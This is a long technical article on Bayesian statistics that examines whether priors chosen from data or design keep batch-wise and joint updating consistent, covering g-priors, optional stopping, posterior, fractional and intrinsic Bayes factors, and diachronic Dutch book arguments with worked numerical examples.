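The observed slope is 2 in every batch, so a prior centred on it would have given 2 on every route. The g-prior gives three answers because it pulls the slope towards zero with a strength that depends on how much data the analyst had when she set it. A g of 4 is small, and with g = 100 the three means are 1.980, 1.996 and 1.984.

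Unlike with Jeffreys's rule, repeating the same design does not make the two routes agree under the g-prior. Two identical batches have twice the information of one, so the joint prior is twice as precise as the prior from the first batch. A popular version of the g-prior multiplies the covariance by the number of observations, n, so that the prior carries a fixed fraction of the information in an average observation. With this version and the same g throughout, batches with the same mix of covariate values produce the same prior, so the routes agree. The routes still disagree when the mix differs between batches.

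### Lewis's proposal to change the updating instead

Nicholas Lewis, who works on combining different kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity, blames the problem on the updating, whereas most statisticians who notice it blame the priors. Lewis (2013), in *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships*, starts from the fact that when two experiments are independent given θ, their likelihoods multiply but their Fisher information adds. Ordinary updating multiplies in the new likelihood and leaves the old prior unchanged, so the Fisher information from the second experiment never enters the prior.

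He therefore treats the two experiments as one and applies Bayes' rule once:

p(θ | A, B) ∝ L_A(θ) L_B(θ) √(I_A(θ) + I_B(θ)),

where L_A and L_B are the likelihoods. Neither the product nor the sum depends on the order. When a third experiment arrives, the analyst multiplies in its likelihood, adds its Fisher information, and computes the prior again. In the coin example, the expected number of tosses for the whole plan is 10 + 1/p. The resulting posterior mean is about 0.274, between the two sequential answers.

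This applies the strategy of recomputing the prior at each step to designs instead of outcomes, and it gives up prior sufficiency in the same way, because the analyst has to store the likelihood and the Fisher information separately. Lewis accepts this. He argues that if a posterior from an earlier experiment needs this treatment, so does an expert's prior with the same shape. He would treat the expert's opinion as if it came from an imaginary observation with its own likelihood and Fisher information. But many different imaginary observations could produce the same opinion, and they would require different corrections. An expert who can say how probable she thinks each value of θ is may not know which observation to choose.

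### The coverage evidence

The case for the proposal rests on coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated samples. In one of Lewis's tests, experiment A measures θ and experiment B measures θ³, both with normally distributed error. His example is the radius of a sphere, which one could estimate from either its circumference or its volume. Jeffreys's rule gives a flat prior for A and a prior proportional to θ² for B, and each works well for its own experiment. Lewis simulated both experiments many times and counted how often the true value fell outside the central 90% of the combined posterior. Ideally it would fall below the interval 5% of the time and above it 5% of the time.

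| Prior for the combined data | True value below the interval | True value above the interval | True value inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (A first) | 2.0% | 8.7% | 89.3% |
| θ² (B first) | 7.0% | 2.4% | 90.6% |
| From the summed Fisher information | 5.7% | 5.6% | 88.7% |

The combined prior clearly balances the two kinds of error better. This matters when estimating the chance that θ exceeds some limit, which the flat prior understates and the θ² prior overstates. But the combined prior does slightly worse than the others on how often the interval contains the true value, so the improvement is narrower than the figures for each side suggest.

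Lewis ran a second test on counts of a rare event, with one experiment that fixes the number of trials and another that fixes the number of events. Each experiment's own Jeffreys prior gave better coverage when that experiment was analyzed alone, and the combined prior gave better coverage when the two were analyzed together. He takes this as evidence against the likelihood principle. But the simulations can only persuade someone who already cares about coverage, because coverage is an average over datasets that did not occur, and the principle says that such datasets are irrelevant.

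### Objections to the proposal

A later version of the method was discussed on Gelman's blog. A commenter named Corey pointed out that Bayes' rule with a single prior trivially gives the same posterior in whatever order the experiments are analysed, so the inconsistency is an argument against choosing a prior relative to the first experiment. Lewis's coverage results show that none of the priors from the separate experiments performs well for the combination. This is a reason to want a different prior, but it does not show an error in Bayes' rule.

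Another commenter, Daniel, objected that Bayesian probabilities are not supposed to match the frequency of anything, and said he would rather use a moderately informative prior that keeps estimates in a sensible range. Lewis answered that most scientists he knows want their uncertainty ranges to be valid as confidence intervals. For climate sensitivity, the prior has a large effect on the upper end of the range because the likelihood often stays well above zero even at extremely high values.

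The statistician Christian Hennig doubted that a method without Bayesian updating should be called Bayesian. Lewis replied that the same doubt would then apply to objective Bayesian methods in general, which are meant to choose priors by formal rules instead of personal belief. He also agreed with Corey that the "prior" in his method is best seen as a weighting function. This settles much of the dispute, because if the function is a device for producing intervals with good coverage, there is no reason to expect its output to work as the prior for the next update. Lewis also reports that a simple likelihood ratio method, which uses no prior, gives almost identical results.

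Keith O'Rourke, another commenter, thought the argument over priors distracted from a more serious problem. Different studies rarely measure exactly the same quantity, so a model that assumes one shared value may be wrong whatever the prior. None of the rules for combining Jeffreys priors addresses this.

### Optional stopping

The designs so far were settled in advance, but experimenters often look at the results as they come in and decide whether to collect more, which is called optional stopping. With a fixed prior, this makes no difference to the posterior, because the stopping rule changes the likelihood only by a constant factor. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to argue that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) varied his simulations and found that whether it is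 a problem depends on the kind of prior.

Rouder's simulation gives equal prior probability to a null hypothesis, under which the mean of some normal data is 0, and an alternative, under which the mean comes from N(0, 1). It generates 20,000 datasets from each hypothesis, drawing a new mean from the prior for each dataset from the alternative, and calculates the posterior odds for each dataset. The odds are calibrated if they match the actual proportions. For example, among datasets with odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null, the null should have generated 3.5 times as many as the alternative. The odds matched the proportions both with ten observations per dataset and when sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the dataset had 25 observations.

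De Heide and Grünwald then tried a standard Bayesian t test, where the alternative has a Cauchy prior on the effect size. When they drew the effects from this prior, the odds were again calibrated. But when they fixed the true effect at a reasonable value, 0.3 standard deviations, calibration was slightly off with ten observations and badly off with optional stopping. In experiments that stopped early, the reported odds were too high.

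They fix the effect because hardly anyone believes the default prior. If an old fertiliser grows corn to 2 metres, the standard Cauchy prior (with effects in metres) gives a chance of more than 1 in 20 that a new one will add at least another 6 metres. Calibration averaged over such effects is little guide to real experiments. They also asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys's prior for a coin whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under that prior, and most declined. The bet wins 11 cents if p is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and loses a dollar if p is within 0.01 of one half.

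This failure, however, occurs because the Cauchy prior describes the effects poorly, and optional stopping makes the results more sensitive to that mismatch. It is unrelated to sequential coherence, because the prior is fixed.

The g-prior fails in a different way. In another example from de Heide and Grünwald, a researcher has 20 pots of wheat with fertiliser doses from 0.1 to 2, and plans to add a second set of 20. After adding three pots with the lowest doses, she decides to look at the results. She could use the prior for the 23 pots she has or the prior for the 40 she planned. In the version of the g-prior that scales with n, going from 20 pots to 23 raises the prior variance by about 14% for a given g. If she always uses the current design, she can't run a simulation like Rouder's, which draws the effects from the prior, because she won't know which prior applies until she stops. If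 she always uses the largest planned design, she can run the simulation, but an unexpected extra batch would make all her earlier analyses wrong in retrospect.

Optional stopping also makes the design depend on the outcomes. If the researcher adds pots only because the first results were inconclusive, then the covariates depend on those results, and so does her prior, because it depends on the covariates.

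De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into three types, and the table adds how each fares on sequential coherence.

| Type of default prior | Example | Do batch-wise and joint updating agree? | Calibrated when effects come from the prior? | Calibrated at a fixed true value under optional stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: special priors for certain quantities that both hypotheses share | 1/σ for the unknown standard deviation in a t test | Yes | Yes, at every σ | Yes |
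| I: other priors that ignore the design and the data | Cauchy prior on the effect size | Yes | Yes | No |
| II: priors that depend on the design or the data | g-prior, Jeffreys's prior for a coin | Not in general | Undefined | No |

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, had a separate type for priors whose form depends on the stopping rule. Jeffreys's prior for a coin shows why this separate type might be useful. The prior is proper when the number of tosses is fixed, but improper if the plan is to stop after three heads in a row, because the expected number of tosses then grows without limit as p, the probability of heads, approaches zero.

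Some Bayesian tests handle optional stopping in another sense, by limiting false positives. Suppose the null hypothesis is a single distribution, the hypotheses start at even odds and the analyst keeps the same prior for the alternative throughout. If she rejects the null only when the odds in its favour fall below 0.05, she will reject a true null at most 5% of the time, no matter when she stops. De Heide and Grünwald note that this guarantee extends to the t test, because the unknown standard deviation has a type 0 prior, but not to a common default test for two-by-two tables of counts.

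Their remedy is to attach instructions to each default prior, stating which inferences it suits. Jeffreys's Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior would be acceptable for testing a coin with a fixed number of tosses, but not with a more complicated stopping rule. In the example from Kass and Wasserman, the analyst could then report Beta(3.5, 7.5) after her ten tosses, but the instructions would not allow her to use it as the prior when someone continues tossing until the next head.

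## What happens to Bayes factors when the prior is taken from the data?

Most of the examples so far concern estimates, where a modest change in the prior changes the answer slightly and matters less as data accumulate. Comparisons between hypotheses can be more sensitive to the prior. The standard Bayesian tool for these comparisons is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods. A marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so the choice of prior can determine which hypothesis has the higher marginal likelihood. Analysts without a firm prior are therefore tempted to take one from the data.

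### Why Bayes factors are so sensitive to the prior

Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, illustrate the problem with n observations from N(θ, 1). The null hypothesis is θ = 0, and the alternative gives θ the prior N(0, K). The Bayes factor for the alternative is

(1 + nK)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × nK/(1 + nK)],

where z is √n times the sample mean. Suppose there are 100 observations with mean 0.3, so that z = 3.

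| Prior variance K | Posterior mean of θ under the alternative | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 for the alternative |
| 100 | 0.300 | 1.1 for the null |
| 10,000 | 0.300 | 11.1 for the null |

The estimate hardly changes across the three priors, because it depends only on how the prior's height varies near 0.3, and all three are nearly level there. The Bayes factor depends on the height itself. A wide prior is low near 0.3 because it spreads its weight over values far from there, so the observed data have little probability under the alternative.

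O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, stresses that this sensitivity does not fade as the sample grows. Philip Dawid and David Draper replied in comments on the paper that the prior changes the Bayes factor by a bounded amount, which enough data will outweigh. Both points are right. Going from K = 1 to K = 10,000 divides the Bayes factor by about 100 whatever the sample size, which matters a great deal when the evidence is 10 to 1 but hardly at all when it is a billion to one.

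An improper prior makes things worse because its scale is arbitrary. For example, the analyst can multiply a flat prior over an infinite range by any constant c. The constant cancels in the posterior but remains in the Bayes factor, which can therefore take any positive value. When there are many models, each with its own parameters, Berger and Pericchi consider it essentially impossible to avoid this problem by asking an expert for proper priors.

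The crudest way to take a prior from the data is to centre it on the observed result. Pawel (2025), in *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, uses a trial of the drug baricitinib in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The estimated log hazard ratio was −0.14 (negative values mean fewer deaths), with a standard error of 0.064. Eight earlier trials had suggested a much larger benefit, which Pawel turns into the prior N(−0.56, 0.12²). With that prior for the alternative, his formula gives a Bayes factor of about 23 in favour of no effect, because the alternative predicted a far larger benefit than the trial found. Moving the centre of the prior to −0.14 and keeping the same spread gives a Bayes factor of about 5 against no effect. Shrinking the spread to zero as well raises it to 11, the most that any prior could produce.

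### Ordinary Bayes factors agree across batches

With a fixed prior, Bayes factors are sequentially coherent. The Bayes factor for A and B together equals the one for A times the one for B, provided the analyst uses her posterior from A as the prior for B.

Wagenmakers demonstrates this in *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* with an invented study of neck pain. In each of ten pairs, one patient receives chiropractic treatment and the other a sham. A pair counts as a success if the treated patient reports less pain, and θ is the chance of success. The null hypothesis is θ = 1/2, and the alternative gives θ the uniform prior Beta(1, 1). Batch A has five successes and batch B has five failures.

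Under the null, the full sequence has probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. Under the alternative, its probability is the average of θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵ over the uniform prior, which is 5! × 5!/11! = 1/2772. The Bayes factor in favor of the null is therefore 2772/1024, or about 2.71.

When the data are analysed in batches, the five successes have probability 1/32 under the null and 1/6 under the alternative, a Bayes factor of 5.33 against the null. The posterior is Beta(6, 1), which strongly favours further successes. With this posterior as the prior for batch B, five failures have probability 1/462, compared with 1/32 under the null, so batch B gives a Bayes factor of 14.44 for the null. Dividing 14.44 by 5.33 gives 2.71 again. On a log scale, as in Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part III*, the two batches contribute −1.67 and 2.67, which sum to 1.

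If the analyst had reused the uniform prior for batch B, she would have found a second Bayes factor of 5.33 against the null. Multiplying the two gives 28 against the null, although the full data favour it. Wagenmakers concludes that sensitivity to the prior, which many statisticians regard as the Bayes factor's main weakness, keeps it coherent, because the same five failures have to count against the null under one prior and for it under another. He speculates that any other method of comparing models is either equivalent to a Bayes factor or incoherent.

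The example shows that coherence requires some sensitivity to the prior, but it gives no guidance on which prior to start from. Starting from Beta(10, 10) gives 1.23 for the null, and Beta(1/2, 1/2) gives 4.06. Both analyses are as coherent as the one with the uniform prior.

### Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor

In 1991 Murray Aitkin proposed averaging the likelihood over the posterior instead of the prior. This removes the undefined constants and most of the sensitivity to the prior. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, write the resulting average as

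m(x, x) / m(x),

where m is the marginal likelihood and m(x, x) is its value for the data repeated twice. It is the probability that someone who has seen the data would give to seeing exactly the same data again.

For the ten pairs, the posterior under the alternative is Beta(6, 6). The likelihood averaged over this posterior is about 1/1400, compared with 1/1024 under the null, so the posterior Bayes factor is 1.37 in favor of the null.

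Suppose the analyst works in batches and carries her posterior forward as before, but scores each batch by averaging its likelihood over the posterior she holds after seeing it. After batch A the posterior is Beta(6, 1), and the average probability of five successes is 6/11, which is 17.5 times the probability of 1/32 under the null. After batch B the posterior is Beta(6, 6), and the average probability of five failures is 3/52, or 1.85 times the probability under the null. The product of the two Bayes factors is about 32 against the null, whereas the joint analysis slightly favoured the null.

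Batch B counted 14.44 to 1 for the null in the ordinary analysis. Here it counts against the null, because the alternative adjusts to the failures before the analyst scores its predictions of them. Writing out the alternative's marginal likelihoods shows why the two routes differ:

ordinary, in batches: m(A) × m(A, B)/m(A) = m(A, B)

posterior, in batches: m(A, A)/m(A) × m(A, B, B)/m(A, B)

posterior, all at once: m(A, B, A, B)/m(A, B).

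In the first line m(A) cancels and leaves the joint answer. No such cancellation turns the second line into the third.

In the Bayesian Spectacles post *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past*, Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau test the method on a general law such as "all ravens are black". The null is θ = 1, the alternative again puts a uniform prior on θ, and all n observations confirm the law. The ordinary Bayes factor for the law is n + 1. The posterior Bayes factor is (2n + 1)/(n + 1), which stays below 2 however large n is, a result they call preposterous.

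Aitkin accepts the bound because he holds that there cannot be strong evidence for an exact value against a general alternative. But the bound disappears if the analyst scores the ravens one at a time. The i-th raven then contributes a factor of (i + 2)/(i + 1), and the product over n ravens is (n + 2)/2, which grows without limit. After 100 ravens, the Bayes factor is 1.99 if she scores them all at once and 51 if she scores them one by one, so Aitkin's principle holds only if she never updates sequentially.

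The method also penalises complexity very lightly. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) puts the penalty for each extra parameter at about 0.35 on the log scale, whatever the sample size n, while the penalty in an ordinary Bayes factor grows as half the logarithm of n. The fitted posterior appears to predict the data better than the true parameter value. Some applied work still uses the method. *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* (2021) uses it as one of several tools for comparing models, and acknowledges the criticism that the method uses the data twice.

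### O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor

A less drastic approach is to divide the data into a training sample, which turns a vague prior into a proper one, and a remainder, which the analyst uses to compare the hypotheses. (A later section covers data splitting for estimation.) The result depends on which observations she picks for training. O'Hagan avoids the choice by taking a fraction b of the whole likelihood. In place of the marginal likelihood he uses

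q(b, x) = ∫ π(θ) p(x | θ) dθ / ∫ π(θ) p(x | θ)^b dθ.

Any constant factor in the prior π appears in both integrals and cancels. W. R. Gilks, another commentator on the paper, rewrote q as the average of p(x | θ)^(1−b) over a posterior formed from p(x | θ)^b. The powers b and 1 − b add to one, so the data count once. Aitkin's method uses the full likelihood to train the prior and then uses all of it again, so the data count twice.

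Suppose the analyst applies this to the ten pairs, starting from the uniform prior and setting b to one divided by the batch size, so that each training fraction is worth one observation. When she reaches batch B, she uses her posterior from A as the prior and takes a new training fraction from B.

Using all the data at once gives b = 1/10. For the alternative, the denominator of q is the integral of θ^0.5 (1 − θ)^0.5, which is π/8 or 0.393 (here π is the number), so q is 1/1089. For the null, q is (1/2)⁹ = 1/512, so the fractional Bayes factor is 2.13 in favor of the null.

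In batch A, b = 1/5, and the fraction amounts to one success. A first success has probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so setting it aside leaves the Bayes factor at 5.33 against the null. In batch B, the fraction amounts to one failure. After five successes, a failure has probability 1/7 under the alternative and 1/2 under the null, so the analyst sets aside evidence that favors the null by 3.5 to 1. This reduces the factor for batch B from 14.44 to 4.13 in favor of the null, and the combined factor is 1.29 against the null.

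| Method | Batch A | Batch B, after A | Both batches multiplied | All ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.33 against the null | 14.44 for | 2.71 for | 2.71 for |
| Posterior | 17.45 against | 1.85 against | 32.2 against | 1.37 for |
| Fractional | 5.33 against | 4.13 for | 1.29 against | 2.13 for |

Taking no second fraction from batch B doesn't fix this. The product is then 2.71, which still differs from 2.13.

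Two features of the example exaggerate the problem. The uniform prior is already proper, so it needs no training, and O'Hagan thought that yes-or-no data would need separate treatment. The split between batches is also as uneven as possible. If batch A has three successes and two failures and batch B has the reverse, the fractional method gives a Bayes factor of 1.93 in batches and 2.13 jointly, and the posterior method gives 1.40 in batches and 1.37 jointly.

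Dawid objected that the choice of the fraction b can matter as much as the choice of prior it replaces. Raising b from 1/10 to 1/5 lowers the joint answer for the ten pairs from 2.13 to 1.80. O'Hagan recommends the smallest workable fraction when the analyst isn't worried about outliers or a badly chosen prior, and a larger one, such as 1/√n, when she is. The fraction must shrink towards zero as the sample grows, or the method may not converge on the null when it is true.

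James Berger and Julia Mortera showed in the same discussion that for a normal mean with known variance 1, the fractional Bayes factor equals an ordinary Bayes factor under a particular prior. With b = 1/n, that prior is centred on the null value and has variance (n − 1)/n. It depends only on the sample size, so in this case O'Hagan's method is equivalent to using a design-dependent prior. The variance is 3/4 for four observations and 7/8 for eight, and it approaches 1 as n grows, so the prior changes less and less as data arrive.

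### Intrinsic Bayes factors

Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor keeps real training samples but makes them as small as possible. A minimal training sample contains just enough observations to turn the improper priors into proper posteriors. As *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) notes, using such a sample removes the undefined constants but makes the Bayes factor depend on which sample the analyst picks. The intrinsic Bayes factor therefore averages over all minimal training samples. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) lists versions that use the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean, or the median.

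The type of average can greatly affect the result. O'Hagan took 15 measurements published by Charles Darwin, divided them by 20, and tested whether their mean was 1, assuming a variance of 1. One observation is enough for training, so there are 15 possible Bayes factors. They range from 3.85 to 48,968 in favour of the null, and the largest come from training on outliers. Their arithmetic mean is 3,364 and their geometric mean is 20.8. Berger and Pericchi recommend averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result, which gives 6.62. The fractional Bayes factor is 3.81, and Adrian Raftery calculated an ordinary Bayes factor of 3.9 using a normal prior with variance 1.

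A single training sample, chosen once and kept, causes no incoherence. The analyst learns from it first and counts evidence only from the remaining data, so the ordinary product rule applies. Averaging over all possible training samples breaks the agreement between batch-wise and joint updating. When five observations are added to Darwin's 15, there are 20 possible training samples, and the old average includes none of the new ones. The analyst could keep the average over the original 15 and multiply it by the ordinary Bayes factor for the new data. The product rule would then hold for later batches, but the result would depend on which batch came first, because only that batch would supply training samples.

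Sometimes the first batch contains no training sample. Suppose the analyst of the ten pairs starts from the improper prior θ⁻¹(1 − θ)⁻¹. The smallest sample that gives a proper posterior is one success and one failure, and that posterior is always uniform. The intrinsic Bayes factor for the full data is therefore 630/256, or about 2.46, in favor of the null, whichever average she uses. Batch A contains only successes, so she can't calculate an intrinsic Bayes factor from it.

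Berger and Pericchi also derive an intrinsic prior, which *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection* defines as the prior whose ordinary Bayes factors approximately match the intrinsic ones in large samples. For the mean of normal data with variance 1, this prior is a normal distribution centred on the null value with variance 2. It gives a Bayes factor of 5.48 for Darwin's data. *Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2008) describes a similar prior that reproduces the fractional Bayes factor in large samples.

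Pericchi pointed out to O'Hagan that the intrinsic prior in the normal example is fixed, so using it directly restores sequential coherence. O'Hagan replied that a match in large samples is a curiosity and no reason to think the prior represents anyone's beliefs. This is a fair objection to calling the prior a statement of belief, but a weaker one to using it as a convention, since the fractional method also relies on a convention when the analyst sets b.

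### Recomputing the evidence

Mulder and colleagues base their default test on the fractional Bayes factor, so users have to recompute the evidence with every new batch. Only the spread of their prior comes from the data. They centre the prior on the boundary between the hypotheses because O'Hagan's original version centres it on the estimate. With that centring, a hypothesis such as "group 1 scores higher than group 2" gets too little credit for being more specific than an unconstrained model. As the groups grow, Mulder and colleagues' prior approaches a fixed distribution.

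Recomputing gives one answer for any given set of data, but the analyst can no longer isolate what the latest batch contributed. For the ten pairs, the fractional Bayes factor moves from 5.33 against the null after batch A to 2.13 for it after both batches, a shift towards the null by a factor of 11.3. Analysing batch B with the posterior from A gives 14.44 by the ordinary method and 4.13 by the fractional one. This matters in replication research, where the Bayes factor for the second study given the first is a measure of whether the replication succeeded.

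### The dispute over using the data twice

In his book *Statistical Inference*, Aitkin extended his method to the whole posterior distribution of the likelihood. He draws parameter values from each model's posterior, computes the likelihood ratio for each pair of draws, and compares the models by the distribution of these ratios. He notes that critics persistently accuse the approach of using the data twice or violating temporal coherence.

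Gelman and colleagues find this charge rather vague. Their main objection is that Aitkin draws the parameters of the two models separately, while a Bayesian comparison based on the likelihood ratio needs one joint distribution over both sets. They compare a Poisson model with a binomial model of five trials, after observing a single count of 3. The joint distribution supports the binomial much more strongly than Aitkin's separate draws do. They add that when one model is a special case of the other, his procedure roughly reproduces the p-value of a classical likelihood ratio test.

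Aitkin (2012), in *Comments on the review of Statistical Inference*, answers that a joint distribution is artificial because the two models can't both be true, and that adding a third model would change the comparison between the first two. This is a reasonable objection to the joint construction, but it does not apply to the ordinary Bayes factor, which uses one marginal likelihood per model and stays the same when a third model is added.

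Aitkin also argues that the likelihood is a function of the data and the parameters, and that Bayesians make inferences about any such function through its posterior distribution. The likelihood does have a posterior distribution within a single model whose posterior is proper. But Bayes' rule updates the odds between models using the likelihood averaged over the prior, so he needs some other justification for using the likelihood averaged over the posterior as evidence.

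His criticism of ordinary Bayes factors is stronger. He calls it an anomaly that a Bayes factor can support a value well outside the interval of plausible values from the same data. In the first table of this section, for example, the 95% interval for θ with K = 10,000 runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, yet the Bayes factor is 11 to 1 in favour of θ = 0.

Aitkin also cites a much-studied set of 82 observations of galaxies, modelled as a mixture of an unknown number of normal distributions. Six groups of prominent Bayesians produced seven different posterior distributions for that number. One put a probability of 0.999 on three components, while another spread its probability over 3 to 13. Aitkin blames the prior settings, which the analysts had tuned to the data to make their computations run well. If he is right, the coherence of the formula was little help because the priors were not fixed in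 advance. His own method gave high probability to three components without this tuning. However, it averages over the posterior, so it fits every model to the data before scoring it, which is a more thorough form of tuning.

Gelman and colleagues agree that Bayes factors depend on features of the prior that analysts can't test and often set arbitrarily, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that an undefined or arbitrary Bayes factor is a sign that the model needs a better prior. They reject both intrinsic Bayes factors and Aitkin's method as ways to avoid finding one.

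Aitkin had earlier said that O'Hagan was himself open to the charge of "using the data thrice", in the full sample, the training sample and the likelihood. Gilks's formula shows that this count is wrong, because the powers of the likelihood add up to one. *The Lindley paradox* allows using data twice but calls for careful justification, because the practice so often leads to overfitting.

### The case for tolerating some incoherence

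O'Hagan said the only real drawback of his method was that it is difficult to apply coherently to data that arrive in sequence. Objective Bayesians can defend accepting this drawback. Berger and Pericchi grant that carefully elicited priors are an attractive ideal, but observe that virtually all published model comparisons use default methods. In practice, the alternative to a slightly incoherent default is therefore often an arbitrary vague prior, which can go badly wrong even though it is perfectly coherent, as the first table shows.

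Subjective Bayesians do not accept this. Dennis Lindley told O'Hagan that it was better to think about θ and what it means to the scientist, and that no one who does so ends up with an improper prior. Wagenmakers acknowledges the view that mild incoherence is acceptable in exchange for good default priors, but suspects that the subjective Bayesians are essentially correct. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng doubted that sequential incoherence was the fractional Bayes factor's only drawback, since it has no direct Bayesian interpretation even for a single dataset.

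The degree of incoherence depends on the method. Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman described a prior built from a small fraction of the likelihood as "asymptotically coherent", because its dependence on the data vanishes in large samples. The dependence does not vanish in Aitkin's method, which reuses all the data at every sample size. Berger and Mortera thought the coherence problems of properly defined intrinsic Bayes factors were not serious unless the sample was quite small. For very small samples, they recommended using the intrinsic prior directly.

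## Is it irrational to let the data change the prior?

Subjective Bayesians regard a loss of sequential coherence as a fault in reasoning that convenience cannot excuse, but Bayes' rule alone does not prove them right. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the usual arguments for the laws of probability cover only the probabilities a person holds at one time. In these arguments, p(θ | A) is her present price for a bet on θ that is called off unless A occurs. Requiring her to adopt p(θ | A) as her distribution once she has seen A takes a further assumption.

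The best-known argument for that assumption is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money whatever happens. A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* traces the first one to Paul Teller, who published it in 1973 and credited it to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis's argument shows that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditioning, even if the bookmaker knows nothing about the world that the other person doesn't.

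### Three trades on a coin

The learner who squares every likelihood is an easy target, because when her probability for the heads-prone coin is 0.75, she expects it to fall. Reason and colleagues set out the argument as three trades, each at a price the learner considers fair. With $100 tickets, they go as follows:

1. Before the toss, the bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $100 if the coin is heads-prone. She pays $75.
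2. Also before the toss, he buys a promise from her. After the toss, she will pay him whatever she then thinks such a ticket is worth. That will be $96.43 with probability 5/8 or $25 with probability 3/8, so she charges $69.64.
3. After the toss, he buys an identical ticket from her at her new price.

The money she receives in the third trade is exactly what she owes on the promise. When they find out which coin it is, the ticket she bought pays her the same amount she owes on the ticket she sold. That leaves the $75 she paid and the $69.64 she received, so she loses $5.36 whichever coin it is and however it lands.

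These trades work because her current probability differs from the average of her later ones. The learner who moves only halfway to the Bayesian posterior satisfies the martingale condition for the coin, so the bookmaker needs a different ticket, one that pays $100 if the coin is heads-prone and the next toss is heads. Starting at 0.5, she values this ticket at $37.50. She would value it at $62.50 after a head and at nothing after a tail, for an average of $31.25, so the same three trades cost her $6.25. A learner is safe from every ticket of this kind only if she plans to adopt the conditional distribution after each result she thinks possible.

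### The largest sure loss

A bookmaker who could raise the stakes without limit could take any amount, so the size of the loss means little until someone caps the stakes. Reason and colleagues require the learner's wealth to cover the most she could owe on everything she has sold, ignoring whatever she holds. They prove that the largest sure loss is then a fraction

D/(1 + D)

of her initial wealth. Here D is the total variation distance between her current distribution and the average of the distributions she expects to hold later, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. For the learner who squares likelihoods, D is 0.0536 and the bookmaker can take 5.1% of her wealth.

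The proof is short. Suppose she starts with wealth 1, and write f for the net payoff of the tickets on the target that she trades at the start, P for her current distribution and Q for the average later one. Because she considers every trade fair, a bookmaker who guarantees himself L must have

L ≤ E_P(f) − E_Q(f) ≤ D × (max f − min f).

The limit on her debts means the range of f is at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D). The three trades reach this bound at the largest stake the limit allows.

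The analyst who recomputes her data-centred prior whenever data arrive has the distribution N(1, 0.200) for θ after the four observations in batch A. The average of the distributions she expects to hold after four more observations is N(1, 0.2236). The two differ most in the probability they assign to θ lying within 0.46 of 1. She gives this a probability of 0.696 now and expects to give it 0.669 on average later, so D is about 0.027 and the bookmaker can take at most 2.6% of her wealth.

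He can do slightly better with tickets that also depend on batch B. Under her current model, she should move her estimate 4/9 of the way from 1 to the mean of batch B, but she plans to move it halfway. With these tickets, D is about 0.036, and the largest sure loss is 3.4%.

Bets on θ can't be settled because nobody can observe θ, and Reason and colleagues state their result for observable quantities. The bookmaker could instead use the average of a very long run of later observations. If he has to bet on a single later observation, its noise hides most of the discrepancy and D drops to about 0.005. More data also shrink D, to about 0.003 for bets on θ with 40 observations in each batch.

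The analyst can avoid this Dutch book by carrying her posterior from batch A forward as a fixed prior, because she then plans to update by conditioning. The bookmaker can't exploit the fact that she took her original prior from batch A. The argument therefore counts against her plan to recompute the prior, but not against a data-dependent prior that she sets once and keeps.

A Dutch book reveals an inconsistency among a person's own valuations, but it doesn't tell her whether to change her present distribution or her plan. (Reason and colleagues measure the size of such inconsistencies with an incoherence ratio, which a later section covers.)

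### Plans, lapses and changes of mind

The Dutch book argument applies only to someone who plans in advance how she will update her probabilities. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* concedes that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who chooses new probabilities after learning something, however she chooses them. The bookmaker has to place the first two trades before the data arrive, so he must already know which way her prices will move.

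An analyst who sets her prior by a published empirical Bayes formula can be offered bets that guarantee her a loss, because everyone knows how she will respond to each possible dataset. An analyst who sees her results, dislikes them and picks another prior on a whim avoids this, although most people would trust her less. So a sure loss is at best a partial test of whether a revision is reasonable.

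The argument may also prove too much, because it supports the Reflection principle, which applies the martingale condition to all of a person's future opinions, however she comes to hold them. Suppose she expects to be drunk at a party by midnight and sure that she can drive safely. She shouldn't be sure now that she will be able to drive safely then, even though a bookmaker who knew her habits could profit from the difference between her two opinions. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses whether cases like this should lead us to reject all such arguments, including Lewis's. The philosopher Rachael Briggs had proposed a test to separate Dutch books that expose incoherence from those that exploit a person's justified doubts about her future self. The article argues that her test makes the standard for coherence too strict and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

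Whatever the right test is, the analyst can't easily defend herself by saying she distrusts her future opinion. The partygoer doesn't endorse the opinion she will have at midnight, but the analyst chose her rule and intends to publish what it produces. If she thinks the recomputed posterior will summarise the evidence better, she has no obvious reason to keep a narrower distribution now.

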